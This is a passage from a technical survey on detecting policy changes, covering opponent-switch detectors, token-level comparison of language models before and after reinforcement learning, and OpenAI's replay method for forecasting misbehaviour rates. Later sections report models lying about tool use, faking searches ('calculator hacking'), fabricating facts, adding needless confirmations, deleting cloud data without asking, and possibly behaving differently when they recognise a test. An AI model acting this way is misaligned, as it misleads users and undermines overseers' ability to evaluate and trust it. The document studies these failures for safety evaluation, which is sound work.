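Hernandez-Leal, Zhan and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Switches Against Non-Stationary Opponents*, require the limit to rise n times in a row. They prove that n of the order of log δ/log ε is enough to detect a switch with probability 1 − δ. They assume that the opponent makes a mistake or a random move with probability at most ε per step and doesn't switch while the agent is learning. With ε = 0.1, for example, three independent random moves in a row have probability at most 0.001.

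A switch may cause no errors if the agent stays in situations where the opponent's old and new policies look the same. In the energy market, a bid of 35 beats both an opponent who bids 34 and one who bids 20. An agent that had settled on 35 wouldn't notice if the opponent returned to 20, and would keep bidding more than it needed to. The agent's own policy causes this failure of overlap. To address it, DriftER keeps making occasional exploratory bids even after it has found the best one.

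Error rates can mislead in other ways. *A probability theoretic approach to drifting data in continuous time domains* (2019) gives an example of a change in the data that leaves a classifier's error rate the same, so detectors that monitor only that rate miss it. A model that learns quickly can hide a change by adapting before errors build up. In tests on data streams, *The Blind Spot Paradox* (2026) reports that a detector monitoring a fixed model missed no changes, but that fixing the model lowered accuracy in recovering from them by about 24 percentage points. The overall error rate can also rise without any switch in policy if play moves into states where the opponent is harder to predict.

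### The running-error test

OPS-DeMo largely avoids that last problem by working out how much error to expect in each state. Mridul, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection in Multi-Agent MDPs*, give the agent a bank of policies the opponent might be using, with a trained response to each. The agent starts by assuming one of them, and keeps a running error for every policy in the bank. Each time the opponent acts, the algorithm does the following:

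1. It calculates the observed error, 1 − π(a|s), which is large if the policy rarely takes that action.
2. It calculates the error to expect if the opponent is following the policy, Σ p(1 − p), where p runs over the policy's action probabilities in that state. If the opponent is following some other policy, it takes the expected error to be (n − 1)/n for n possible actions.
3. It forms a weighted average of those two expected errors, with weight α on the first. This is the decay.
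4. It adds the observed error to the running error and subtracts the decay, keeping the result between zero and a threshold.
5. If the assumed policy's running error reaches the threshold, the agent concludes that the opponent has switched. It adopts the policy with the lowest running error and halves that error, to avoid switching again too soon.

Suppose the assumed policy brakes before an obstacle with probability 0.8, and α is 0.9. The expected errors are 0.32 and 0.5, so the decay is 0.338. Braking changes the running error by 0.2 − 0.338 = −0.138, and not braking changes it by 0.8 − 0.338 = +0.462. If the assumption is right, the running error falls by 0.018 per obstacle on average, but if the car has switched to braking only 20% of the time, the running error rises by 0.342. With a threshold of 5, detecting that switch would take about 15 obstacles, and detecting a switch to 60% would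 take nearly 50.

As long as the opponent follows the assumed policy, the expected change in the running error is zero or negative in every state, so visiting different states doesn't raise the error on average. But the test can only detect policy changes that raise the error. If the car began to brake before every obstacle, the running error would fall each time, and the algorithm would never report the change.

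The test also fails for policies that choose almost evenly among their actions. If the assumed policy brakes with probability 0.5, the observed error and the decay are both 0.5 whether or not the car brakes, so the running error would not change even if the car stopped braking altogether. Mridul and colleagues acknowledge this problem and leave it to future work. Comparing how probable the observed actions are under each policy in the bank would help, since ten obstacles in a row without braking are 1,024 times as likely under a policy that never brakes as under one that brakes half the time.

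Mridul and colleagues tested OPS-DeMo on a grid where two predators have to catch two prey at the same time. One predator switched targets every 100 steps, and the other had to infer the current target from its partner's moves. The adapting predator earned an average reward of 90.0 per episode (standard deviation 18.8), compared with 60.1 (standard deviation 53.0) for a single PPO policy trained with a switching partner. The PPO policy received only the current state as input, so the gain shows that tracking a partner's recent actions is useful. They tested no other switch detector, so the results don't show that the running error is the best way to do this tracking.

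Accuracy here is the share of steps in which the assumed policy was the true one. It improved as α rose from 0.8 to 0.99, though the paper shows this only as a graph and gives no average detection delay. A higher α makes the running error climb faster after a switch but leaves less margin for random variation. At α = 1, the running error wouldn't fall on average even when the assumption was right, so chance alone would eventually trigger an alarm.

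An agent that can't see its opponent's actions has to rely on the outcomes of their games. In *Towards Efficient Detection and Optimal Response against Sophisticated Opponents*, Yang, Hao and colleagues (2018) infer that an opponent is using an unknown policy when the agent's win rate over recent episodes falls below a threshold. Averaging over more episodes makes detection more accurate but slower. The win rate also depends on both the opponent's policy and the states in which the games took place, so it can't separate the two alone.

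### Newer methods

DriftER and OPS-DeMo assume that the opponent keeps one policy for a while and then switches abruptly. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) points out that when all the agents are learning, their policies change constantly, so an interaction history never comes from one stable set of policies. There may then be no single change point to detect, and if a log is split into "before" and "after", each part averages over many policies.

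Some recent methods replace the yes-or-no decision with probabilities. *Hierarchical Belief Modeling for Zero-Shot Opponent Adaptation in Partially Observable Multi-Agent Navigation* (2026) gives an agent four sub-policies, specialised for aggressive, defensive, territorial and economic play. After each match, the agent uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each opponent type and mixes the sub-policies accordingly. Because it updates only between matches, it can't adjust the mix when an opponent changes policy during a match.

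Other methods choose a response without identifying the opponent's policy. *Orchestrating Level-$K$ Policies Against Unknown Opponents in Partially-Observable Dynamic Games* (2026) describes two ways for an agent to choose among trained policies. It can classify the opponent first, or it can learn from reward alone which policy to use. The second way suits a player who only wants to win, but the agent's choice does not directly show an observer whether the opponent's policy changed. The agent may change its response because the situation changed, and it may keep the same response after the opponent's policy changes.

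## Comparing a language model before and after reinforcement learning

A developer who has just trained a language model normally still has the old version, so they don't need to estimate either policy from logs. They can give both versions the same prefix and read off the probability each assigns to every possible next token. Because each chosen token becomes part of the state, one different word early in a reply changes every state that follows.

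Comparing finished replies can badly overstate a change in policy. Suppose training changes only how a model chooses the first word of its answer to a maths problem, so that the old and new versions would continue any given text in the same way after that. Their replies could still have hardly a sentence in common, because they continue from different first words. Only comparing the two versions on the same text would show that their policies differ at a single position.

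### Scoring both versions on the same text

Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, compared Qwen2.5-32B, a model from Alibaba, before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this training, the model writes several replies to each problem and a program checks the final answers. The algorithm then makes the tokens in correct replies more probable and those in wrong replies less probable. They studied two trained versions, named after their training recipes. SimpleRL keeps the model fairly close to the original. DAPO drops the usual penalty for moving away from the original and allows larger increases in a token's probability at each update.

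The main test used problems from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest:

1. The trained model answered each problem 32 times.
2. At every position in its replies, both the original and the trained model received the text up to that point.
3. The researchers calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two models' probabilities for the next token.

The trained model's replies thus served as a probe set of states that the new policy visits. On the 2024 contest, the divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL. Each trained model was scored on its own replies, so the gap between these figures may be partly due to differences in the text, not only in the policies.

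Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers token by token, changed more positions than reinforcement learning did, and changed them by more. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, contrasts this per-token training with a form of reinforcement learning that tunes whole responses. A reward for the whole reply might have been expected to change the model more broadly. The supervised model learned from 42,000 examples distilled from another model, DeepSeek-R1, so some of its broader change may come from imitating an unfamiliar style.

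The way the researchers calculated the divergence also hides some changes. When generating text, the models chose only from the shortest list of most probable tokens whose probabilities added up to at least 0.7, and the main results compare these shortened lists. Suppose the original model gives its most probable token a probability of 0.75 and the trained model gives the same token 0.99. Both lists contain only that token, so the divergence is zero, although it would be about 0.08 on the full distributions if there were one alternative token. The shortened lists are the right ones to compare when describing how the models behave under this setting. Meng and colleagues repeated the analysis with estimates of the full distributions, and the great majority of positions still showed almost no change.

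### Where the choices change

The average divergence was highest near the start of a reply, where the model chooses an approach, and rose slightly again near the end, where it formats the answer. Individual replies varied a lot. The token itself was a poor predictor of divergence. "The" was among the most frequent tokens at positions with high divergence, but the two models hardly differed at most positions where it appeared.

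Even at positions where the divergence exceeded 0.1, the trained model's most likely token was among the original model's top three in over 80% of cases for DAPO and over 90% for SimpleRL. For DAPO, only about 5% of these tokens had a probability below 0.01 in the original model.

The researchers also followed one training run of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They scored every checkpoint on the same replies, written by the final checkpoint, so changes in the text couldn't affect the trend. The divergence from the original model grew throughout training, and fastest at the positions where it was already largest. Because the replies came from the end of the run, this analysis could miss choices that changed early in training and led to text the final model no longer writes.

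### Cross-sampling

A small divergence at most positions doesn't show that the remaining positions explain the gain in accuracy. Meng and colleagues tested this with a procedure they call cross-sampling, in which one model writes the reply and the other occasionally supplies a token:

1. Both models read the problem and the text so far.
2. If the divergence between their next-token probabilities is at or below a threshold, the main model chooses the next token. If it is above the threshold, the second model chooses.
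3. Both models read the text with the new token added, and the procedure repeats.
4. After a set number of interventions, the main model finishes the reply alone.
5. The researchers check the answer, then return to the prefix from before step 4 and continue with a larger number of interventions.

Returning to the prefix is a form of restarting from a saved state. In forward cross-sampling, the original model generates the text and the trained model changes some of the tokens. Reverse cross-sampling swaps these roles. The table gives the average number of tokens that had to change for the model generating the text to roughly match the other's accuracy.

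| Contest and training recipe | Main model | Changed tokens per reply | Main model's accuracy alone | Accuracy with changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, SimpleRL | Original | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | Over 25% |
| 2024, SimpleRL | Trained | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5% | Under 8.3% |
| 2024, DAPO | Original | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | Over 44% |
| 2024, DAPO | Trained | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | Under 8.5% |
| 2025, SimpleRL | Original | 13 (1.5%) | 5.3% | Over 14% |
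| 2025, SimpleRL | Trained | 31 (4.7%) | 12.7% | Under 4% |
| 2025, DAPO | Original | 230 (6.5%) | 5% | Over 33% |
| 2025, DAPO | Trained | 181 (9.9%) | 32% | Under 4.5% |

These counts leave out interventions in which the second model supplied the same token as the first. In the first row, the trained model intervened about 75 times per reply but changed only 38 tokens.

### How a few tokens can change the result

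Suppose a model can begin a 1,000-token reply by writing an equation or by trying numbers. The original model chooses the equation with probability 0.2 and the trained model with probability 0.9. After that choice their policies are identical, and both models get the answer right 60% of the time after an equation and 10% of the time otherwise. The original's accuracy is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 20%, and the trained model's is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 55%. The policies differ at only one of the 1,000 positions, but the choice made there determines which text the model continues.

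If the trained model supplied the first token, the original would also reach 55%. The closed-loop policy effect is large even though the two policies agree in almost every state, because the trained model's choice of first token leads to states where both do better.

In the experiments, accuracy rose gradually with the number of forward interventions and fell gradually with the number of reverse ones. No single token was decisive, but the first few interventions made a measurable difference even though the main model wrote the rest of the tokens. Many of the substituted tokens were reasonable alternatives that a human reader might have treated as equivalent to the originals.

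Meng and colleagues conclude that training steers the model towards lines of reasoning that were already accessible to it. But a series of plausible choices can be very improbable as a whole. If a reply depends on 38 independent choices, each with a probability of 0.3 in the original model, that model would make all of them about once in 10²⁰ attempts. Its chance of solving the problem could be higher, because other replies may also reach the right answer. Still, having the right token among the top three at every step is weak evidence that the original model could have found the whole solution without this training.

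### Limits of the cross-sampling results

Recovering the trained model's accuracy was bound to be possible with a low enough threshold. At a threshold of zero, the second model supplies every token on which the probabilities differ, so the mixed replies have exactly the same distribution as its own. The experiment's contribution is to show how few changes were enough. A bound in the paper doesn't predict this. If the rule uses KL divergence with a threshold ε, the KL divergence between the mixed replies and the second model's replies is at most

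ε × (expected number of tokens left to the main model)

With ε = 0.03 and 900 such tokens, the limit is 27 nats, so the two sets of replies could be almost completely different.

The counts also understate how much the procedure depends on the second model. Both models have to score every position to decide where to intervene, so no one could list the 38 changed tokens in advance and add them to the original model's replies. Accuracy rose only slowly when the researchers replaced tokens at random positions, which confirms that location matters. However, that comparison counted replacements that left the token unchanged, and random replacements usually fall where the models agree, so they change fewer tokens. Matching the number of changed tokens would have made the test fairer.

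Reverse cross-sampling may lower performance simply by mixing two models. On the 2025 problems, the mixed replies did about a percentage point worse than the original model alone, though a difference that small deserves little weight. Inserting tokens from a third model at the same positions would help separate this effect from the loss of what training had added.

The main divergence figures cover only text that the trained models wrote, and the models may agree less often on other text. In SimpleRL's own replies to the 2024 problems, fewer than 2% of positions had more than a near-zero divergence. In reverse cross-sampling, where the text also contained tokens from the original model, the divergence passed the threshold of 0.05 at about 8% of positions. Part of the gap may arise because the second figure is an average of per-reply percentages, which gives short replies as much weight as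 long ones. Scoring both models on replies written entirely by the original model would show whether they agree less often on its text.

The cross-sampling results all come from contest mathematics, where a program can check the answer. The researchers found that divergence was similarly sparse for DAPO on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, but did not report cross-sampling there. In conversation or creative writing, the outcome may not depend on a small number of choices.

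A training experiment gives only limited support for concentrating on the tokens that change most. Average accuracy on three contest data sets rose from 42.5% to 45.1% when Meng and colleagues gave extra weight to tokens whose probabilities were changing quickly, and to 44.9% when they gave it to tokens whose probabilities were changing slowly. Each figure averages three training runs, so the 0.2-point difference can't show which kind of token should get more weight.

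### Predicting what a model will forget

Training on one task can make a model worse at others, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, propose that the amount a model forgets can be predicted from how much its policy changes on the new task alone. Their measure is

E[KL(π₀(·|x)‖π(·|x))], with x drawn from the new task

Here π₀ is the original policy, π is the trained one and x is a prompt. This treats the model's whole reply as one action.

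They tested the idea most thoroughly on a small image classifier:

1. They first trained a network on pictures of handwritten digits and of clothing. For each digit, any label of the right parity counted as correct, so a picture of a 4 could be labelled 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8.
2. They then trained it further on the digits only, using reinforcement learning or supervised examples, with about 500 results per method from different settings and stages of training.
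3. For each result, they measured the KL divergence on the digits and the loss of accuracy on the clothing.

Results from both kinds of training fell along the same curve. A quadratic function of the KL divergence fit the amount of forgetting with an R² of 0.96. The R² was 0.93 with the direction of KL reversed, 0.80 with total variation, and between 0.34 and 0.58 with measures of how far the weights or internal activations had moved.

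The researchers trained the language model Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools, and tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. When the two methods reached similar accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning had left the benchmark scores almost unchanged, whereas supervised fine-tuning had lowered them. The quadratic fit was weaker for the language model (R² = 0.71), which the researchers attribute to noise in the estimates of KL and accuracy.

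They also tested whether closeness to the original classifier could explain the advantage of reinforcement learning. Suppose that, for a picture of an even digit, the original classifier assigns a probability of 0.5 to "4", 0.25 to "8", 0.05 to "0" and 0.2 to odd digits. Keeping only the correct answers in their original proportions raises the probability of "4" to 0.625. This is the always-correct policy with the smallest KL(new‖old), 0.22. Always answering "0" is also correct, but its KL is 3.0. Supervised training on labels chosen to stay as close as possible to the original caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that the chosen answers matter more than the training method, at least in the small classifier.

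Reinforcement learning tends to keep a model close to the original because it trains on answers the current model produces. Shenfeld and colleagues compared four training methods on the science questions. With the two methods that used the current model's answers, the model had a smaller KL divergence from the original and forgot less, whether or not the method also used wrong answers.

### A weaker relationship in a second study

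Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, but their results don't fit a simple rule based on KL. They trained Llama and Qwen models on one task at a time and measured the average drop in accuracy on other tasks, including mathematics and safety tests. One group of supervised models learned from correct answers written by a larger model, and another from correct answers the original model had written before training. The table shows two of the training tasks, the general-knowledge test MMLU and the arithmetic puzzle Countdown.

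| New task | Training | Llama 1B: KL | Llama 1B: drop (points) | Qwen 1.5B: KL | Qwen 1.5B: drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Original model's answers | 39.3 | 34.6 | 3.0 | 14.0 |
| MMLU | Larger model's answers | 48.4 | 28.9 | 9.2 | 11.9 |
| MMLU | Reinforcement learning | 4.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Countdown | Original model's answers | 796.7 | 25.3 | 896.1 | 19.5 |
| Countdown | Larger model's answers | 1,254.7 | 24.2 | 846.6 | 29.5 |
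| Countdown | Reinforcement learning | 70.6 | −0.6 | 34.9 | 0.9 |

Reinforcement learning had the smallest KL and the smallest drop in every case. But of the two supervised versions, the one with the larger KL forgot less, for both models and both tasks in the table. On a third task, following instructions, the larger KL went with more forgetting. The correlation across all the models, methods and tasks was 0.52, which corresponds to about 27% of the variance. Chen and colleagues estimated each KL from only 100 examples, so some of the close comparisons may be due to chance.

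KL values are also hard to compare between tasks. The Llama model had a KL of 70.6 after reinforcement learning on Countdown and forgot nothing, but a KL of 39.3 after supervised training on MMLU, where it lost 34.6 points. The KL for a reply adds up over its tokens, so a longer reply can have a higher total even if the policy changes little at each token.

The models trained on the original's own answers forgot a great deal, even though keeping only a model's correct answers gives the target with the smallest KL(new‖old), as in the digit example. One explanation is that repeated training on a limited sample of answers pushed their policies well past that target, which would fit their large measured KL. A lower learning rate reduced the forgetting but also left them worse at the new task.

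Supervised models trained on fresh answers, generated at the start of every pass through the data, matched or beat ordinary supervised models on the new task with little or no forgetting. Chen and colleagues also removed the KL penalty from reinforcement learning and found about the same trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting in most cases. These tests support the view that learning from the current model's answers is the main protection against forgetting. That conclusion doesn't depend on KL predicting the exact amount forgotten.

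### From one set of inputs to another

Measuring how much two policies differ on inputs from the new task doesn't limit how much they can differ on other inputs, and the same is true of any probe set. In the image experiment, digits and clothing look different, and each picture came with an extra input marking its task, so the network could in principle have changed all its digit labels without changing its answers for clothing. The close fit must therefore come from how training changed the network, which uses the same weights for both tasks. As with policy churn, an update for one input can alter the outputs for many others. Shenfeld and colleagues found that training steps that caused a larger KL change on digits also tended to point more in the direction of worse performance on clothing, but they say they can't fully explain the mechanism.

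A relationship fitted to one model and training set-up may therefore fail if either changes. Chen and colleagues showed this with simulated policies, each a bell curve or a mixture of two. When the starting policy had separate peaks for old and new behaviour, simulated reinforcement learning kept the old peak almost intact. When the starting policy had only one peak, it caused slightly more forgetting than simulated supervised training. Even with two peaks, it began to cause forgetting when the new task was far from the starting policy.

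The forgetting that both studies measure is also narrower than a change of policy, because a model could become much more abrupt, or refuse different requests, and still score the same on the old benchmarks. KL on the new task is useful for choosing among versions from similar training runs when prompts from the old tasks are unavailable or too varied to cover. If the developer has kept some of those prompts, they can measure the change directly by giving them to the model before and after reinforcement learning.

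## Replaying real conversations with a new model

A company that runs a chatbot already has a large supply of prompts for comparing models, in the conversations its users have had. In June 2026 OpenAI published a method called Deployment Simulation, which uses these conversations to forecast how often a new model will misbehave after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

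1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Use another language model to grade the replies for each known kind of misbehaviour. The share of bad replies is the forecast.
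5. After release, apply the same grader to real conversations with the new model, and compare.

They write X → Y for replies by model X to prefixes from model Y's deployment. The arrow doesn't show the order of release. The forecast for GPT-5.4 is 5.4 → 5.2, because GPT-5.2 was the model in use before it. In the notation used for the driving agent, the rate of a kind of misbehaviour b is

r(X → Y) = Σ d_Y(s) π_X(b|s)

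where d_Y(s) is how often prefix s comes up in Y's deployment. The prefixes are a probe set drawn from the old policy's visits, so the difference between 5.4 → 5.2 and 5.2 → 5.2 estimates the fixed-state policy effect on the old mix of conversations. But the company wants to know how often GPT-5.4 will misbehave with its own users, who may bring it different conversations. The forecast is accurate only if the mix of prefixes stays much the same, or changes in ways that don't affect the rate.

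### The forecasts for GPT-5.4

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, spanning the deployments of GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.4. The conversations came only from users who allow OpenAI to use their data, and the researchers left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate speech, and most of the others were forms of deception or evasion. The researchers fixed the GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at how the model had behaved in use, although they had improved the simulation after the model's release. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

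The table shows six of the 20 categories, as cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

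The replay predicted almost exactly the tripling in the rate of lying about tools. Its worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had run a search. The actual rate was about 21 times the forecast. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the releases. It also reports a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates on a logarithmic scale, but that figure is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others whichever model is in use. With both GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, for example, fabricated facts were more than 60 times as common as extremism, so any forecast based on which kinds are usually common would correlate well with the actual rates.

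Williams and colleagues compared the forecasts with two simpler methods. One was Challenging Prompts, a test OpenAI already used, made up of prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. In 13 cases over three releases, the rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replays predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and Challenging Prompts predicted 7 (54%). Three of the test's six misses concerned extremism, where it found no unsafe replies from any model, so it couldn't predict a change. With smaller changes included, the replays predicted the direction of 20 out of 27 changes and Challenging Prompts predicted 16.

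The other method was to assume that each rate would stay the same as under the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the replays came closer than this in 11 of the 20 categories, but their average score was slightly worse. The score measures how improbable a forecast made the observed number of cases, so common misbehaviours dominate it. The replays' large error on fabricated facts roughly cancelled out their success on lying about tools. Calculator hacking made their total worse, but they would have scored slightly worse than the other method even without that category.

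The replay forecasts were more accurate than the previous rates in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9. But this way of dividing the categories favours the replays, because the previous rate is by definition wrong by at least that factor in the first group. Before release, a company can't know which group a category will fall into, only which forecasts differ sharply from the current rate. For GPT-5.4, eight forecasts differed from GPT-5.2's actual rate by a factor of at least 1.5, and the rate moved in the predicted direction for five of them.

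### Separating the sources of error

A forecast can fail because the new model's users bring different conversations, or because the replay doesn't reproduce the conditions of real use. To tell these apart, the researchers waited until GPT-5.4 was in use and replayed its own conversations with GPT-5.4 itself. That gave them three comparisons:

| Comparison | What differs | Name of the error |
|---|---|---|
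| 5.4 → 5.2 with 5.4 → 5.4 | The prefixes | Prefix fidelity |
| 5.4 → 5.4 with real GPT-5.4 traffic | The test environment | Environment fidelity |
| 5.4 → 5.2 with real GPT-5.4 traffic | Both | Full forecast |

The second comparison resembles the check for missing state in a simulator. Both sides use the same model and prefixes, so any difference not due to chance must come from an error in the replay, such as incorrect text-generation settings or tool results.

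Each error is the larger rate divided by the smaller. Suppose the forecast is 10 cases per 100,000, a replay on the new prefixes gives 20, and the actual rate is 15. The prefix error is a factor of 2 (20/10) and the environment error is a factor of 1.33 (20/15). These errors are in opposite directions and partly cancel, so the full error is only a factor of 1.5 (15/10). Two larger errors can therefore combine into a small overall error, and a later forecast may do much worse if they no longer cancel.

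For GPT-5.4, the environment accounted for most of the largest errors. If the replays had reproduced real conditions perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been about a factor of 2.5. For calculator hacking, this means the environment error was at least a factor of eight. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that the replays used a different text-generation system from the one that served real users, a mismatch they have since corrected.

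Part of the shift between the two sets of prefixes may be a consequence of the new policy rather than a change in what users ask, because the prefixes from GPT-5.4's deployment contain that model's earlier replies and its users' reactions to them. The comparison also measures only how the shift affects GPT-5.4. Replaying both sets of prefixes with GPT-5.2 could give a different figure, for the same reason that the order of changes mattered in the driving example.

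Comparing two replays, instead of comparing a replay with real traffic, can reduce the environment error. For harassment, the forecast of 36.5 is 35% below GPT-5.2's actual rate of 56.0. But the simulation undercounted harassment for both models, and its rate for GPT-5.2 was only 37.6. Comparing 37.6 with 36.5 predicts almost no change, which is much closer to the actual rise of 13%. This works only if the simulation distorts both models' rates by a similar factor, which it may not do if the new model uses its tools differently.

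OpenAI has since adopted this comparison. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compares 5.6 Sol → 5.5 with 5.5 → 5.5 to forecast the behaviour of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three new models. The forecast predicted about the same amount of disallowed content overall, with sexual content rising from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. The median environment error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. However, OpenAI treated a change as significant if it had less than a 10% probability of arising by chance, and did not correct for testing many categories, so testing 20 categories could produce about two false alarms even if nothing had changed.

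### Changes within one deployment

Misbehaviour rates also varied from week to week while the same model was in use. For a typical category, this variation was larger than the change from one model to the next. But for the categories that varied most, the changes associated with replacing the model were larger than the week-to-week variation.

An analyst who compared the last month of an old model with the first month of a new one could therefore mistake ordinary variation for a change of policy. Some of the variation may come from changes in what users ask, for example when students return to school. But OpenAI also updated the system prompt and made other adjustments during the deployments, and Williams and colleagues couldn't separate these effects. For a language model, a new system prompt is a change in state, just as a new kind of question is, but the company controls only the prompt.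 Replaying the same saved conversations under the old and new system prompts would show how much of the change came from the prompt.

The number of times a rare misbehaviour appears also varies by chance. The study's sample for GPT-5.1 contained about 200,000 conversations over four weeks, or 50,000 a week. A misbehaviour with a constant rate of 10 per 100,000 would appear about five times a week, and could easily appear three times one week and eight the next.

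The researchers sampled prefixes from a long period to cover more kinds of conversation. They now think using only the most recent traffic might have given better forecasts.

### One reply at a time

A replay changes only the last reply. The old model wrote all the earlier replies, and the conversation stops before the user can respond to the new one. Suppose the old model tends to refuse a certain request and users then rephrase it. The saved prefixes will contain refusals and second attempts that would never have occurred with a new model that complies at once. Replays also call for caution because, in the experiments on inherited goal drift, some models acted quite differently when they continued another model's history instead of their own.

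In preliminary tests, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts. The error decomposition also gives some reassurance. The prefixes in 5.4 → 5.4 contain GPT-5.4's own earlier replies, so any harm from using GPT-5.2's conversations should appear in the prefix error, which never exceeded a factor of about 2.5. This result covers only the tracked categories and two similar models. A model with a new ability, such as running tasks in the background for days, might attract conversations that its predecessor never had. The old prefixes would then have no overlap with the states that matter.

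OpenAI also doesn't expect the method to measure misbehaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Even at that rate, a sample of 200,000 replies would contain no cases 37% of the time. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling riskier conversations more often and then correcting for this with the reweighting used earlier for logs. Sampling this way wouldn't detect failures that no old prefix can trigger.

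The search for new kinds of misbehaviour has had only one success, which was retrospective. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and an automated search of replies simulated for that model would have found it before release. This behaviour was fairly common, so the result is little evidence that the search would find a rarer one.

### Whether the model recognises a test

Real prefixes have an advantage over invented ones if a model behaves differently when it detects signs of a test. For a language model, those signs are part of the state, and they may rarely occur in normal use. A model could then pass every test and still misbehave after release, with no change in its policy.

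Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each came from real use or from a test. It classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. In every group of ordinary evaluations, including coding and mathematics benchmarks, it classified at least 98.9% as tests. The model seemed to rely on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions.

They also searched the models' written reasoning for thoughts about grading or oversight. These appeared in 0.12% of real conversations, 0.08% of simulated ones, and 0.8% to 76% of transcripts from ordinary evaluations. In the evaluations for misalignment, this reasoning seemed to influence the model's decisions more often than in the simulations. These comparisons used replays of GPT-5.2's own conversations, so they don't show whether a new model would notice that another model had written the earlier replies.

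### Simulated tools for coding agents

A coding agent's next action depends on files, running programs and network services as well as on the conversation. A single task can involve hundreds of tool calls, many of which change this environment. Recreating the environment exactly is often impractical, and connecting an unreleased model to live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict.

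OpenAI's solution was to have another language model write the result of each tool call. The researchers tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI's staff had given to GPT-5.4, replaying them with GPT-5.5. They supplied the simulator with four kinds of material:

- the original run, so that an identical tool call could return an identical result;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator could run commands;
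- a database of tool calls and their results from other conversations;
- read-only access to network services.

A version of GPT-5.4 then received a real continuation and a simulated one, in random order, and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the extra material and 49.5% of the time with all four kinds, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

That result shows only that one judge couldn't tell the difference. A stronger model or an experienced programmer might have noticed more. Replaying GPT-5.4's tasks with GPT-5.4 itself was a more direct check. The resulting rates of misbehaviour were, in OpenAI's words, "just about, within error bars" of the real ones. But the original run is less useful to the simulator when the new model takes a different path, so the simulation is probably least reliable where the two policies differ most.

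For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took prefixes from internal coding tasks by GPT-5.5 and by an early version of Sol, and had both GPT-5.5 and the final Sol continue each one. Because both continued the same prefixes, differences in the tasks that staff chose to give them couldn't affect the comparison. Sol more often took actions that a user would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. OpenAI later saw an increase of similar size when it monitored Sol's real internal use, but still described the absolute rates as low. The judge, this time Sol itself, mistook the simulated run for the real one 42% of the time.

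### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can't use ChatGPT's private logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations that volunteers had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. They replayed 100,000 of these conversations with GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. In comparisons between two models, the WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

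Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the analysis to five models. For six categories of misbehavior connected with tools and long tasks, replaying old conversations gave errors about 37 times as large as for the rest. Two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting, so they gave the models little opportunity to misbehave in these ways.

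GPT-5.1's calculator hacking appeared at about the same rate on WildChat prefixes as in real use. The models that wrote the original WildChat replies didn't do this, so GPT-5.1 can't have copied it from the prefixes. When a behaviour appears at similar rates on two such different sets of prefixes, the policy is a much more likely source than the mix of conversations.

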